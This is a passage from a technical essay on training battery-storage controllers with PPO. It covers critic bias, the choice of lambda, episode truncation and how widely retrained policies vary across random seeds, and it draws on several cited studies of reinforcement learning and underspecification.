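The critic has to learn the 30-cent drop from experience. After each round of data collection, the algorithm refits the critic to a target for every recorded state, commonly the GAE estimate plus the critic's old prediction. The first recorded shortage therefore lowers the targets of the states shortly before it but, with $\lambda=0.95$, barely changes the target for a state 24 hours earlier. In the next round, the critic predicts lower returns for the states just before the shortage, which lowers the targets of still earlier states, and so on.

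With $\lambda=0$ and a critic that stores each state's value separately, a shortage affects the value estimates one step further back each round. It would take at least 96 rounds to affect a decision made a day earlier, and one of Vemula and Gajula's runs had 732 rounds in total. A neural network can learn the effect faster because it generalises between similar states, but it can also generalise wrongly.

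In each round, Schulman and colleagues update the policy using the old critic, then refit the critic. If they refitted the critic first, it might match the latest data so closely that no prediction errors remained for the policy to learn from. So a new kind of shortage can't affect earlier decisions through the critic until the next round.

Like the policy, the critic needs an input that indicates uncertainty. Suppose one evening in 20 is uncertain, and on the other 19 a sale causes a shortage only 1% of the time. An accurate critic gives selling an error of −0.20 on uncertain evenings and +0.06 on calm ones. A critic that can't distinguish them predicts the average loss, so its error for selling is about +0.05 every evening. If the policy's inputs do indicate the uncertainty, the sampled penalties can partly make up for this. With a delay of five hours and $\lambda=0.95$, they lower the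 estimate for uncertain evenings to about −0.04, which at least has the correct sign. With a delay of 24 hours, the estimate remains positive.

The rarity of shortages also makes the critic harder to train. In this example, one of Vemula and Gajula's rounds totals about 43 simulated days and would contain about two uncertain evenings. Even if the controller sold on both, roughly 85% of rounds would contain no shortage caused by such a sale. A critic can compensate by retaining what it learned from earlier shortages, as long as rounds without them don't overwrite it. To avoid overfitting to the latest batch, Schulman and colleagues limited how far each refit could change the critic.

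Vemula and Gajula made shortages more common by starting half of the proposed training episodes near recorded outages. This gives the critic more examples but may lead it to overestimate how often outages occur, in which case the policy would hold more reserve than real conditions justify.

Many PPO programs, including theirs, rescale the advantages in each small batch to have the same spread, which may work in the opposite direction. This magnifies the gains from selling in batches without shortages, and shrinks everything in batches with a very large penalty, including the penalty itself. Batches without shortages can therefore influence the policy more than their financial importance warrants.

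### Bias and variance

If the critic is wrong and $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage estimates are biased. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, a paper on training language-model agents, give an upper limit for this bias:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \frac{1+\gamma-2\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\epsilon_{\max},$$

where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the critic's largest error. With $\gamma=0.997$, the factor in front is 2.00 at $\lambda=0$, 1.94 at $\lambda=0.95$ and 1.77 at $\lambda=0.99$. At $\lambda=1$ it is 1, and that remaining error comes entirely from $V(s_t)$. Since $V(s_t)$ doesn't depend on the chosen action, an error in it does not bias the comparison between selling and holding. Subtracting it leaves 1.00, 0.94, 0.77 and 0.

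So $\lambda=0.95$ offers little protection in the worst case, where the critic is equally wrong about every state after the sale. It helps more with errors that disappear within a few steps. A critic that hasn't learned to predict tomorrow's shortage is close to the worst case, because its predictions stay wrong for hours.

Setting $\lambda=1$ removes this bias but makes the estimates noisier. In the example, a sale has a discounted outcome of either +0.10 or about −3.67. The mean is −0.20, but the standard deviation is about 1.02, so it would take around 100 such sales before their average would be expected to lie two standard errors below zero. With one uncertain evening in 20 days, that is more than five years of simulated operation, or about 50 training rounds. Real returns also vary with prices, demand and all the later decisions, so even more sales would be needed.

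Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem, because more data reduces variance but not bias. They found that intermediate values of $\lambda$ worked best, while $\lambda=0$ caused too much bias and performed poorly. The best range was 0.92 to 0.99 on a pole-balancing task with 21 seeds, and 0.96 to 0.99 for two-legged walking with nine seeds. When the simulated robot had to stand up from the ground, 0.96 and 1 performed about equally well.

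Recent results differ between tasks. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) compared $\lambda$ values from 0.5 to 0.9 on a grid-shaped test problem. Performance was stable up to 0.8 and clearly worse at 0.9, but the number of training passes for the critic mattered more than $\lambda$. In *Adaptive Grid Refinement for Optimal Feedback Control* (2026), changing $\lambda$ made no significant difference. Lowering $\gamma$ sped up learning, and $\gamma = 0.9$ gave the highest average reward, but training became unstable. These results suggest that no single $\lambda$ suits every task, and that an inadequate critic may be the bigger problem.

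These comparisons measure performance, which can barely change when a policy keeps no reserve. In the example, selling on every uncertain evening costs 20 cents every 20 days, or less than $4 a year for each kilowatt-hour sold. Two values of $\lambda$ could therefore produce nearly the same average return but quite different reserves.

One experiment with language models did measure behaviour. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems with long written reasoning. The reward depended on the answer and apparently not on the length of the solution, but with $\lambda=0.95$ the models soon wrote much shorter solutions and scored worse.

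They traced this to the initial critic, a copy of a reward model that tended to give unfinished text a low score. Its predictions therefore rose as the text grew longer, which produced a spurious positive error at each step. Words near the beginning had more of these errors ahead of them and so received larger advantages, which favoured short solutions. The critic's mistake, rather than an incentive in the reward, changed how the models behaved. A battery critic that overestimates the value of an empty battery could similarly teach a controller to sell too much.

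### When training data end before the shortage

A shortage that occurs after the recorded data end can affect earlier decisions only through the critic's prediction for the last state. Vemula and Gajula recorded 64-hour stretches of two-week episodes, each containing 256 decisions. Even with $\lambda=1$, a shortage 24 hours after a sale would fall outside the recording for the last 96 decisions, more than a third of the total, so the algorithm depends on the critic to account for it.

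The problem gets worse if the simulator treats the end of an episode as the end of the task. The usual convention is to set the value after a terminal state to zero, as *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026), a paper on fair division that also uses PPO, states explicitly. This is reasonable for a robot that has fallen over, but if a battery's episode ends at midnight, it makes all the remaining energy worthless. The best policy is then to sell as much as possible before midnight, so a controller that empties the battery has learned correctly from a badly defined problem.

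*Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026) trains a battery controller on separate days of 1,440 one-minute steps. Each episode uses a randomly chosen day and starts with the battery at a fixed reference level, so selling energy late in the evening cannot cause a shortage the next morning. Any incentive to save for the next day has to come from another term in the reward or from the value the algorithm assigns to the final state.

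Using the critic's prediction instead of zero at midnight would help only if that prediction were accurate. Every training day starts at the reference level, so the critic's training data includes no days that begin with an empty battery. Starting some days at random levels would add some.

Another option is to reward the energy left at the end of an episode. Vemula and Gajula's terminal reward pays 3 cents per deliverable kilowatt-hour, which reduces the gain from running the battery down. But this is far below their penalties of up to $20 for unserved energy, so it doesn't account for outages after the episode ends. They caution that repeated two-week episodes can lead to different behaviour from continuous operation. If decisions cause shortages within a day, the cut-off affects about one fourteenth of a two-week episode but potentially all of a one-day episode.

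Ending an episode at failure can also create an incentive to fail. Schulman and colleagues stopped the walking simulation when the robot fell, and gave it a small constant reward for each step it stayed up. Without this reward, they explain, the policy might learn to end episodes quickly to avoid further penalties. Similarly, if a battery simulator counts only costs and stops at the first shortage, a policy scores better by running short when the penalty for the shortage is smaller than the later costs it avoids.

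### Other ways to credit delayed outcomes

Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on the output of a fixed policy until its predictions were accurate. They then used $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets, so that the final reward reached early predictions at full strength, and kept $\lambda=0.95$ for the policy's advantages, which limited the noise in the policy updates. Together, these changes raised the score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025) also uses separate values of $\lambda$.

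For a battery, this change would raise the weight of a penalty in the critic's target for a state 24 hours earlier from 0.005 to 0.75. It isn't clear that the benefit would be as large as it was for the language models, because they received a single reward at the end, whereas a battery's return accumulates many uncertain revenues and costs. Yuan and colleagues point out that robot and game researchers adopted a lower $\lambda$ because their rewards accumulate in this way.

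An older approach is to let the algorithm look further ahead before it relies on an estimate. In *Stochastic Dispatch of Energy Storage in Microgrids*, Shang, Wu and colleagues (2019) used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, to train a controller for a 500 kWh battery on a small local grid. The algorithm searched over possible actions for the next four hours, under many scenarios for solar output and electric-car charging, and learned from the best average result. The researchers compared it with a version that looked only one hour ahead.

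The one-hour version drained the battery too far by hour 67 of a three-day test and had to recharge it. The power drawn from the main grid then strayed further from its target. The four-hour version kept the charge under control, and over the three days it earned 5% more revenue, caused 8% less battery wear and deviated 21% less from the target. On a second grid, it averaged ¥710 a day in net revenue, compared with ¥561 for the one-hour version.

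In this study, a longer horizon changed how the policy managed charge as well as the return, although the reward concerned a power target rather than unmet demand. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit for modern actor-critic methods. As written, the learning rule sums rewards within the chosen horizon but assigns no value to the state at its end. Training would then have given the one-hour version no incentive to prepare for the next hour, whereas GAE with $\lambda=0$ can still account for later rewards through a good critic. Shang and colleagues also don't report variation between training runs.

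Another possibility is to compare the decision with its alternative by simulating the same evening twice, once with the sale and once without, keeping prices and forecast errors identical. Selling comes out 10 cents ahead if there is no shortage and $3.90 behind, before discounting, if there is one. Price movements that affect both versions equally cancel out, so the comparison is less noisy than the raw return. A shortage still happens only 8% of the time, so the method needs many simulated evenings or a way to sample evenings with shortages more often.

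*Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Battery Trading Across Day-Ahead and Intraday Markets*, by Flaschel, Miskiw and colleagues, uses counterfactual rewards for a related delay. Their PPO controller trades a battery's energy a day ahead, and an optimiser then adjusts the position as prices change during the day, so the consequences of the day-ahead decision become known only later. On German market data from 2019 to 2025, the controller moved from simply exploiting day-ahead price differences to making trades that left room for later adjustments. The gain in profit was limited, and the results are preliminary.

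Unlike GAE, a counterfactual reward can change the controller's incentive. Subtracting the outcome of a fixed alternative decision leaves the incentive unchanged, because the same amount is subtracted whatever the controller chooses. But if the alternative depends on the controller's choice, the subtraction can favour one action over another, and the trained policy may hold a reserve that the original reward did not justify.

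## What happens when the same controller is trained again?

A second training run may end with a very different reserve from the first, even if the reward favours a reserve and the algorithm can link late penalties to the actions that caused them. The most direct evidence comes from Vemula and Gajula, who trained their simulated home-battery controller repeatedly, changed only the seed within each group of runs, and reported the average charge of every policy, including the bad ones.

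### Ten runs with two penalties

The reward is the operating margin (income from customers and exports, minus the cost of wholesale energy, delivery and solar credits) minus a penalty for each kilowatt-hour a home goes without in an outage. In the ten main runs, the penalty applied only to the first five hours of an outage and was $5 per kilowatt-hour in five runs and $20 in the other five.

The reward has no penalty for a low battery, but two small terms act somewhat like one. The first is a credit for energy left at the end of an episode. The second deducts one cent for each kilowatt of difference between the fleet's actual power and the power the policy proposed. The two differ when the policy sets a reserve target above the stored energy and the software charges the batteries without the policy having proposed it. The deduction therefore slightly discourages a policy from raising its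 target without also proposing to charge.

Vemula and Gajula tested all ten policies on the same 100 simulated homes in Houston in 2024, with the same prices and the same 569 household outages. An outage counts as covered if the battery meets the home's entire demand for five hours, or until the power returns. The table gives the annual margin per home relative to a conventional planner that never trades below 20% charge. The planner covered 75% of the outages.

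| Penalty per kWh | Seed | Average charge | Outages covered | Margin against the 20% planner | Energy in and out (kWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | 97.4% | 96.3% | −$55 | 2,323 |
| $5 | 2 | 93.7% | 85.9% | −$88 | 4,198 |
| $5 | 3 | 45.0% | 68.7% | −$238 | 14,809 |
| $5 | 4 | 93.6% | 96.3% | −$26 | 3,566 |
| $5 | 5 | 20.2% | 31.8% | −$210 | 1,440 |
| $20 | 1 | 98.7% | 96.3% | −$93 | 1,106 |
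| $20 | 2 | 96.2% | 86.3% | −$106 | 2,090 |
| $20 | 3 | 89.7% | 89.8% | −$81 | 2,797 |
| $20 | 4 | 56.5% | 91.9% | −$159 | 12,048 |
| $20 | 5 | 10.9% | 31.1% | −$200 | 1,084 |

With the $5 penalty, an operator who replaced the controller from seed 1 with the one from seed 5 would see failures rise from about 4% of outages to 68%, with no change to the reward, data or settings. The $20 penalty didn't prevent this. Its worst run averaged 10.9% charge, which is close to the lowest reserve target the software accepts.

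The newsvendor formula implies a larger reserve when shortages cost more. Here the median of the five runs averaged 94% charge with a $5 shortage penalty and 90% with a $20 penalty, so any effect of the penalty is too small to distinguish from the differences between seeds.

Ranked by average charge, the seeds come in the same order under both penalties, except that seeds 3 and 4 change places. Two unrelated orders of five would match this closely only about 4% of the time. Perhaps the initial weights, or the first few rounds of experience, influence a run so strongly that even a fourfold change in the penalty doesn't override them. The pattern was noticed after the fact in five pairs, so it is only a hint. If it is real, the ten runs contain less information than ten independent runs would.

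Ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often the reserve disappears. In two of them, the controller kept the batteries nearly empty. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

### Failed training or another good solution?

A reserve could vanish because the reward allows several equally good policies, or because some runs never found a good one. The second reason mostly explains the two seed-5 runs. Controllers that gave up backup to trade more profitably would have high margins, but the $5 run earned $184 a year less per home than seed 4. It also covered a third as many outages, so it was worse on both main parts of the reward.

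These two runs hardly traded. Every two-week test window starts with the batteries at 90%, and draining them to 11% each time would account for about 60% of the energy that the $20 run moved in a year. The controller seems to have drained the batteries at the start of each window and then mostly left them empty. The runs that averaged 45% and 56.5% moved far more energy than any others but lost money by doing so.

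The conventional planners give some idea of what the reward favours. One has a soft target of about 90% charge at all times. Another keeps a 10% minimum and raises its reserve to a home's typical five-hour need when the forecast risk of a local outage reaches 10%. This is the behaviour in the running example, written as an explicit rule. The next table compares both with the 20% planner and prices all unserved energy at $5 or $20. The last two columns add the value of the energy saved to the change in margin.

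| Planner | Change in margin | Change in unserved energy | Net gain at $5 | Net gain at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reserve when risk rises | +$10 | −8.8 kWh | $54 | $186 |
| Near 90% at all times | −$104 | −26.2 kWh | $27 | $420 |

At $20, a battery that is always nearly full does much better than one that responds to risk, because long outages drain the battery completely and each extra kilowatt-hour is valuable. At $5, responding to risk is better, but only by about $27 a year. The ten main runs paid only for the first five hours of an outage, so these figures don't apply to them exactly. The figures still suggest that keeping the battery nearly full was sensible in the runs where the controller learned to do so.

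They also suggest that a response to risk would be hard to preserve in retraining. Margins differed by more than $200 between seeds at the $5 penalty, so a habit worth about $27 is incidental for practical purposes, even if the best policy would have it. The advantage may also be unstable, because in 2025 the planner that responds to risk covered slightly fewer outages than the 20% planner (93.7% against 95.8%).

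Vemula and Gajula trained seven more policies of the same design with a penalty that applied to the whole outage. Six of them averaged between 89% and 98% charge, and one averaged 39%. In 12 of the 17 runs where the policy could set its own reserve, it learned to keep the batteries nearly full, averaging above 85% charge. In the other five, it averaged between 11% and 57%.

### Without a reserve setting

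In all 17 runs, the controller chose the reserve target directly as an action, which makes a reserve much easier to learn than when the controller chooses only how fast to charge or discharge.

The table shows how much the operating reserve mattered by comparing the two earlier runs without one to runs where the reserve was fixed or the controller chose it. All the runs had a $5 penalty for the whole outage. Each entry gives the average charge, then the share of outages covered.

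| Reserve while connected to the grid | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the policy | 38.5%, 90.2% | 97.8%, 96.3% |
| Fixed by the designer | 65.4%, 94.7% | 97.0%, 96.3% |
| None | 12.7%, 64.7% | 13.7%, 39.7% |

The last row comes closest to testing whether a penalty for outages produces a reserve without help from the design of the actions. The penalty did not produce one in either run. A plausible reason is that the reserve setting makes a reserve easier to keep, because a policy can hold a high target and leave the charging to the software. Without the setting, the policy has to charge the battery and then avoid selling in each of the day's 96 decisions. Early in training, when actions are largely random, a full battery would rarely last until an outage, so training would provide few examples of its benefit.

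Two runs can't establish this explanation. Both also had poor margins, $149 and $232 below the 20% planner's, so they again look like failed training. Vemula and Gajula tested one PPO implementation with a limited training budget, and they caution that a failure here doesn't mean every learned reserve policy will fail.

### A storm outside the training data

An operator could train several policies and keep the best. Vemula and Gajula did this with the ten main runs. They ranked the runs by 2024 margin minus $20 for each kilowatt-hour unserved in the first five hours of an outage, and selected seed 4 with the $5 penalty.

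They then tested the selected policy on Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021 and which they had excluded from its training. In 2024, the policy had averaged 94% charge and covered 96% of outages. During Uri it covered only 70% of 198 household outages, while the planner with a fixed 20% reserve covered 91%.

The policy's results in other storms did not show this weakness. It covered 97% of outages in a violent windstorm in May 2024 and 98% during Hurricane Beryl that July, compared with 88% and 82% for the 20% planner. Uri was different because high prices coincided with mass outages. From 2021 to 2025, Texas had four days on which wholesale power reached $1,000 per megawatt-hour and at least 250,000 customers lost electricity, and all four fell during Uri. Excluding the storm therefore removed every such day in those years from the training data. The policy lost $909 per home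 that week, compared with $865 for the 20% planner, so it wasn't trading backup for sales at a profit.

The written rule that charges the batteries towards 90% during severe-weather warnings repaired most of the damage. A rule that only banned selling couldn't refill an empty battery. With the charging rule added, the same policy covered 98% of the outages during Uri and lost $123 less per home. Over the whole of 2024, the rule didn't change coverage and changed the margin by less than a dollar.

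The rule guarantees that the battery covers the first five hours of an outage, whatever the policy proposes, if the warning lasts long enough for the battery to charge beforehand, the battery is available to charge, and the home's demand stays within the battery's power and energy limits. Charging the largest battery from its physical minimum of 5% to 90% means storing 42.5 kWh at about 10.8 kW after losses, which takes nearly four hours. The two smaller types need up to two hours.

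Few real outages came with that much notice. In the six Texas counties that Vemula and Gajula studied, 41 outages between 2019 and 2025 reached at least 5% of customers. A warning was active at the start of 85% of these outages, but it had been active continuously for four hours in only eight of them (19.5%). Of the 455 outages that reached at least 1% of customers, only 3% had four hours' notice.

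Four hours is the worst case. A large battery needs less than two hours if it is already half full, but more than three and a half at 11% charge. The rule is therefore least reliable for controllers that have lost their learned reserve, such as those from seed 5. False warnings also cost up to $105 per home over two days in a simulated test with very high prices.

### Average charge and the response to risk

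None of these results shows whether a policy held more charge when the risk of an outage rose. Average charge doesn't predict coverage well. One run with the whole-outage penalty averaged 95% charge but covered only 80% of outages, presumably because its batteries were low at the wrong times. Another averaged 39% charge and covered 90% of outages.

The second of these might have been saving energy for risky periods, but a steady, moderate reserve could produce the same figures. A home that uses 2 kW needs about 10 kWh to get through five hours, around 40% of the smallest battery.

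A strong response is also less likely because the risk forecasts are much less accurate a day ahead than an hour ahead. In 2024, they scored 0.96 for outages in the next hour but only 0.77 for the next 24 hours, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of risky and safe hours. A battery that takes hours to charge can't rely on a signal that becomes accurate an hour before the outage. Staying full may be the better response, and a well-trained policy would then vary its reserve only a little.

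### How much other controllers vary

The seed's effect is easier to isolate with simulated robots. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) used PPO to train a controller to hover a simulated drone, and removed the timing differences that normally make runs in the Gazebo robot simulator hard to repeat exactly. Five runs with the same seed produced networks with identical parameters at every checkpoint, while the final returns of five runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of about 7% of the mean.

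An operator who records the seed and keeps the software, hardware and data unchanged may therefore be able to recreate a controller exactly, which is useful for checking past results. But if the operator adds a year of data, the same seed no longer produces the same sequence of experiences, and nothing in this experiment suggests that the old behaviour would return.

Five seeds are also too few to show the distribution of outcomes. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO and another common algorithm, SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks and measured the average return over each run. Only about 32% of the resulting distributions were consistent with a normal distribution. Many were skewed, and some had two separate peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed, while the others formed a second group with much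 higher returns.

The differences lasted to the end of training. Tanaka and Mahmood compared a run near the bottom (the 5th percentile) with one near the top (the 95th) on 21 tasks where four algorithms all had some success. Over the last 100,000 steps, the gap averaged 33% of the possible score for PPO, 25% for SAC and 11% for TD-MPC, which plans ahead with a learned model of the task. The spread therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and the home-battery study used the one that varied most.

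When results fall into separate groups, a mean and standard deviation can be misleading. On the pendulum task, the range within one standard deviation of the mean excludes the failed group. For the home batteries with the $5 penalty, average charge has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 35 points across the five seeds. No run came close to 70%, and the range from 35% to 105% leaves out the nearly empty batteries but includes impossible charge levels above 100%.

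Small samples can also miss the bad group. If 30% of runs fail, an operator who trains two controllers has a 49% chance of seeing no failure, and one who trains five has a 17% chance.

Some behaviours do come back every time, given a suitable training method. Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks*, trained a simulated regulator to decide how much capital to inject into a network of banks and how to divide it, using ten seeds for each configuration. In one small network, the best action is known to be splitting the whole budget equally between two banks at the centre of the network. The policy could represent this implied behaviour, but only one variant of the training method, which had less noisy updates, learned it in all ten runs.

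In all ten runs on randomly generated networks of ten banks, the same variant learned not to intervene, the best strategy any configuration learned. The standard method didn't learn this in every run, but its median return was also −1.71, so the medians alone don't show the difference in consistency.

However, a simple rule that gives all the available capital to the bank with the largest shortfall scored −1.17, better than any learned policy. All ten runs had therefore learned the same suboptimal behaviour. Similarly, if every new battery controller kept the same reserve, that would be good evidence that the training procedure reproduces it, but weaker evidence that the reward requires it.

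Detering and colleagues also found a failure that resembles the battery runs with almost no reserve. In networks of 200 banks, some policies chose a positive budget but gave every bank a weight of zero, so the regulator paid for the budget and no bank received anything. More training alone didn't fix this, because the updates had shrunk almost to nothing. The budget and the weights had to work together before either was useful, and in some runs the policy never reached that point.

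Most of these studies compare returns. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) measured a behaviour directly, in a language model that writes out its reasoning before deciding whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. To test whether the content of that reasoning matters, Mendi and Bent cut it off halfway and, separately, replaced it with neutral text of the same length. In the original model, cutting the reasoning changed 27.7% of decisions and replacing it changed 40.3%. The gap of 12.6 percentage points suggests that the half they kept was still guiding the decision.

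The model was then trained by reinforcement learning with three seeds and a reward only for correct decisions. The gap was +4.6 points in one run, −7.0 in another and +11.0 in the third. Each result was statistically significant when tested on the conversations from that run alone, so a researcher with a single run could have confidently reported a gap in either direction.

Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run, not the individual test item, is the right unit for comparing rewards. The same applies to a battery's reserve, because testing one controller on a thousand uncertain evenings can measure that controller's reserve very precisely but gives only one observation of what training produces.

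## Why can policies that score alike behave differently?

The home-battery controllers that kept little reserve also had poor margins, so an operator who compared margins would have noticed a problem. A lost behaviour is harder to notice when the new controller scores about as well as the old one. The return is a single number, and policies that act quite differently can have almost the same return. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can yield models that score alike but behave differently elsewhere.

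### Fifty copies of one image classifier

The best-known evidence comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They retrained several kinds of model, changing little except the random seed. They then compared the copies on ordinary test data and on stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary score doesn't.

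In one experiment, researchers trained a common image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on the same photographs. The copies classified an average of 75.9% of new photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on distorted ones. Thirty copies of a larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, had a standard deviation of 0.09 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

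On average, two copies of ResNet-50 also gave different answers for 16% of ordinary photographs, although their overall accuracy was nearly the same. On a set of photographs showing objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51%. A controller's return, like accuracy, is an average, so two controllers with equal returns may act differently on many evenings.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of a language model to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then measured how closely each model's preference for "he" or "she" in sentences that mention an occupation followed the real share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy. The models could do the task whether or not they relied heavily on the stereotype, so their accuracy didn't determine how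 much they relied on it.

The usual explanation for failures under new conditions is that the training data favoured a shortcut. If so, every copy should learn it and fail in the same way. Disagreement between copies suggests instead that the ordinary score doesn't determine the behaviour. The same comparison works for controllers. If every retrained battery controller loses its reserve, the reward or the data probably favour losing it. If only some do, the training procedure doesn't determine whether the reserve is kept.

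The evidence is weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the variation between ten copies of the model within four skin types, and only one type showed variation that was hard to attribute to chance. Later studies have found the pattern in other fields. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a speech-recognition model's word error rate varied across six seeds by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where the seed can affect which goal a policy pursues under changed conditions.

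### What the response to uncertainty is worth

The earlier newsvendor example, with $c=1$, $p=20$ and $\sigma$ equally likely to be 10 or 20, shows how much return depends on the behaviour. A reserve that follows $\sigma$ costs an average of 30.9 per evening, while the best constant reserve, about 26 units, costs 35.3, or 14% more.

Reserves are usually a small part of what a battery's reward measures. If reserves and shortages account for 5% of all costs, the total is about 619 per evening. Losing the response to uncertainty then raises that 5% share by 14%, which adds 0.7% to the total. The table compares this increase with those from other ways of losing the response. The last column assumes that the total cost varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2%, for reasons unrelated to the reserve.

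| Reserve held | Average cost | Increase in total cost | Chance of outscoring a run that follows $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 33, following $\sigma$ | 30.9 | none | 50% |
| Always 26 | 35.3 | 0.7% | 40% |
| Always 33 | 37.1 | 1.0% | 36% |
| Always 16 | 41.6 | 1.7% | 27% |
| None | 119.7 | 14.3% | almost zero |

The constant reserve of 26 is also hard to distinguish from the reserve that follows $\sigma$ by counting shortages, because both run short on 5% of evenings. But the constant reserve's shortages fall almost entirely on uncertain evenings, when it runs short nearly 10% of the time. About two thirds of its extra cost comes from holding more than necessary on calm evenings.

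In general, what matters is the behaviour's contribution to the return compared with the spread between runs. Write $c_B$ for the cost of lacking the behaviour, as before, and $s$ for the standard deviation of the return between runs. If returns are roughly normally distributed, a run without the behaviour outscores a run with it with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{c_B}{s\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

When $c_B$ is much smaller than $s$, this is close to one half. An operator who keeps the best-scoring of several runs then selects mostly for other differences between them, so whether the behaviour survives is largely a matter of chance.

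### Wouldn't a valuable behaviour show in the return?

Comparing returns is enough to show when a controller has lost the reserve as a whole, because losing a useful behaviour lowers the return. A controller that holds no reserve has 14.3% higher costs, a difference well above the 2% spread.

For the response to uncertainty, however, an operator would need about $8(s/c_B)^2$ runs with the response and as many without it, or 65 of each, for the expected difference in average return to reach two standard errors. If only one evening in 20 is uncertain, losing the response adds 0.2% to total cost, and the operator would need nearly 600 of each. Few operators would train that many controllers for an annual update.

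Better testing is only a partial solution. If two controllers differed just in their reserve and faced identical forecast errors, about 165 simulated evenings would be enough for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. But separately trained controllers also differ in how they trade, when they charge and how much they wear the battery. Simulating more evenings measures all these differences more precisely, but doesn't show which one comes from the reserve. The test also has to include the conditions in which the behaviour matters. A year without a severe storm can't show what a storm reserve is worth, however precisely the test measures that year's return.

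Studies in other areas have found that training runs can vary by more than the error researchers normally report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating one training recipe for a language model with different seeds. The choice of 1,000 test questions gave an uncertainty of about ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation from retraining was roughly twice as large. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows in medical-imaging simulations that more evidence is needed to claim that one model outperforms another when variation between seeds is counted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a case from video-game benchmarks in which comparing average scores from five runs per game produced false claims of improvement more than half of the time.

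These studies mainly warn against claiming improvements that aren't real. With a retrained controller, an operator is at least as likely to miss a real loss. They may find no clear difference in return and conclude that the behaviour is still there, even though the comparison could not have detected its loss.

### How runs reach different policies

The simplest reason for runs to differ is that different solutions can score exactly the same. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which early infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$, which both give a rate of 0.1 per day, fit the early data equally well. But about 15% of the population is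 infected at the peak in the first case and 1.5% in the second. In their simulations, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure.

The same problem could arise with a battery controller if the forecasts in its training data were uncertain every evening and reliable every morning. A policy that holds more charge when forecasts are uncertain would then earn the same return as one that holds more charge every evening. The two policies would behave differently only once some morning forecasts became uncertain.

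Each situation in which two actions are equally good doubles the number of policies with the same return, so 20 such situations give $2^{20}$, or about a million, policies. Small errors in the estimated values determine which action the policy takes in each situation, so a new training run will probably produce a policy with different choices.

Near-ties have much the same effect and are more common. On an evening with $\sigma = 20$, the best reserve is 33 units, but any reserve from 28 to 38 costs at most 3.5% more. Averaged over all evenings, the difference is about 0.1% of total cost. Policy updates follow the slope of the return, which is close to zero in this range. Random variation in the training data can then move the reserve more than the reward does.

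Runs can also end at separate *local optima*, policies that no small change improves. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues demonstrated this on a five-by-five grid in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2019). The policy starts in one corner, and two other corners contain rewards, one larger than the other. The grid was small enough to calculate the exact slope of the return, so sampling noise did not affect training. Even so, about 25% of randomly initialised policies ended at the smaller reward.

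A policy that almost always goes to the smaller reward gains almost nothing from a small change of direction, and policies partway between the two solutions score worse than either. Ahmed and colleagues also added a bonus for *entropy*, the randomness of the policy's actions, and reduced the bonus during training. This smoothed the path between the two solutions, and no run ended at the smaller reward.

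In this example, the worse solution has a lower return. If the two rewards were equally large, the starting point would still determine which one the policy went to, but the returns would be the same. A battery might have a similar pair of solutions, where one keeps the battery nearly full and the other trades most of the energy but has more shortages. A mixture of the two could miss many profitable trades and still run out during an outage.

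More training doesn't always help. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) tested 100 seeds on simulated walking tasks. Some unsuccessful seeds eventually reached high rewards with further training, while others led to locally optimal ways of moving. Missing information may also contribute. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), a Q-learning algorithm was run 50 times on a simulated gene-therapy task. Some runs clustered at low returns, and the rest were spread across a broad range of higher ones. When the algorithm also received an input called the cause state, all 50 runs ended with similarly high returns.

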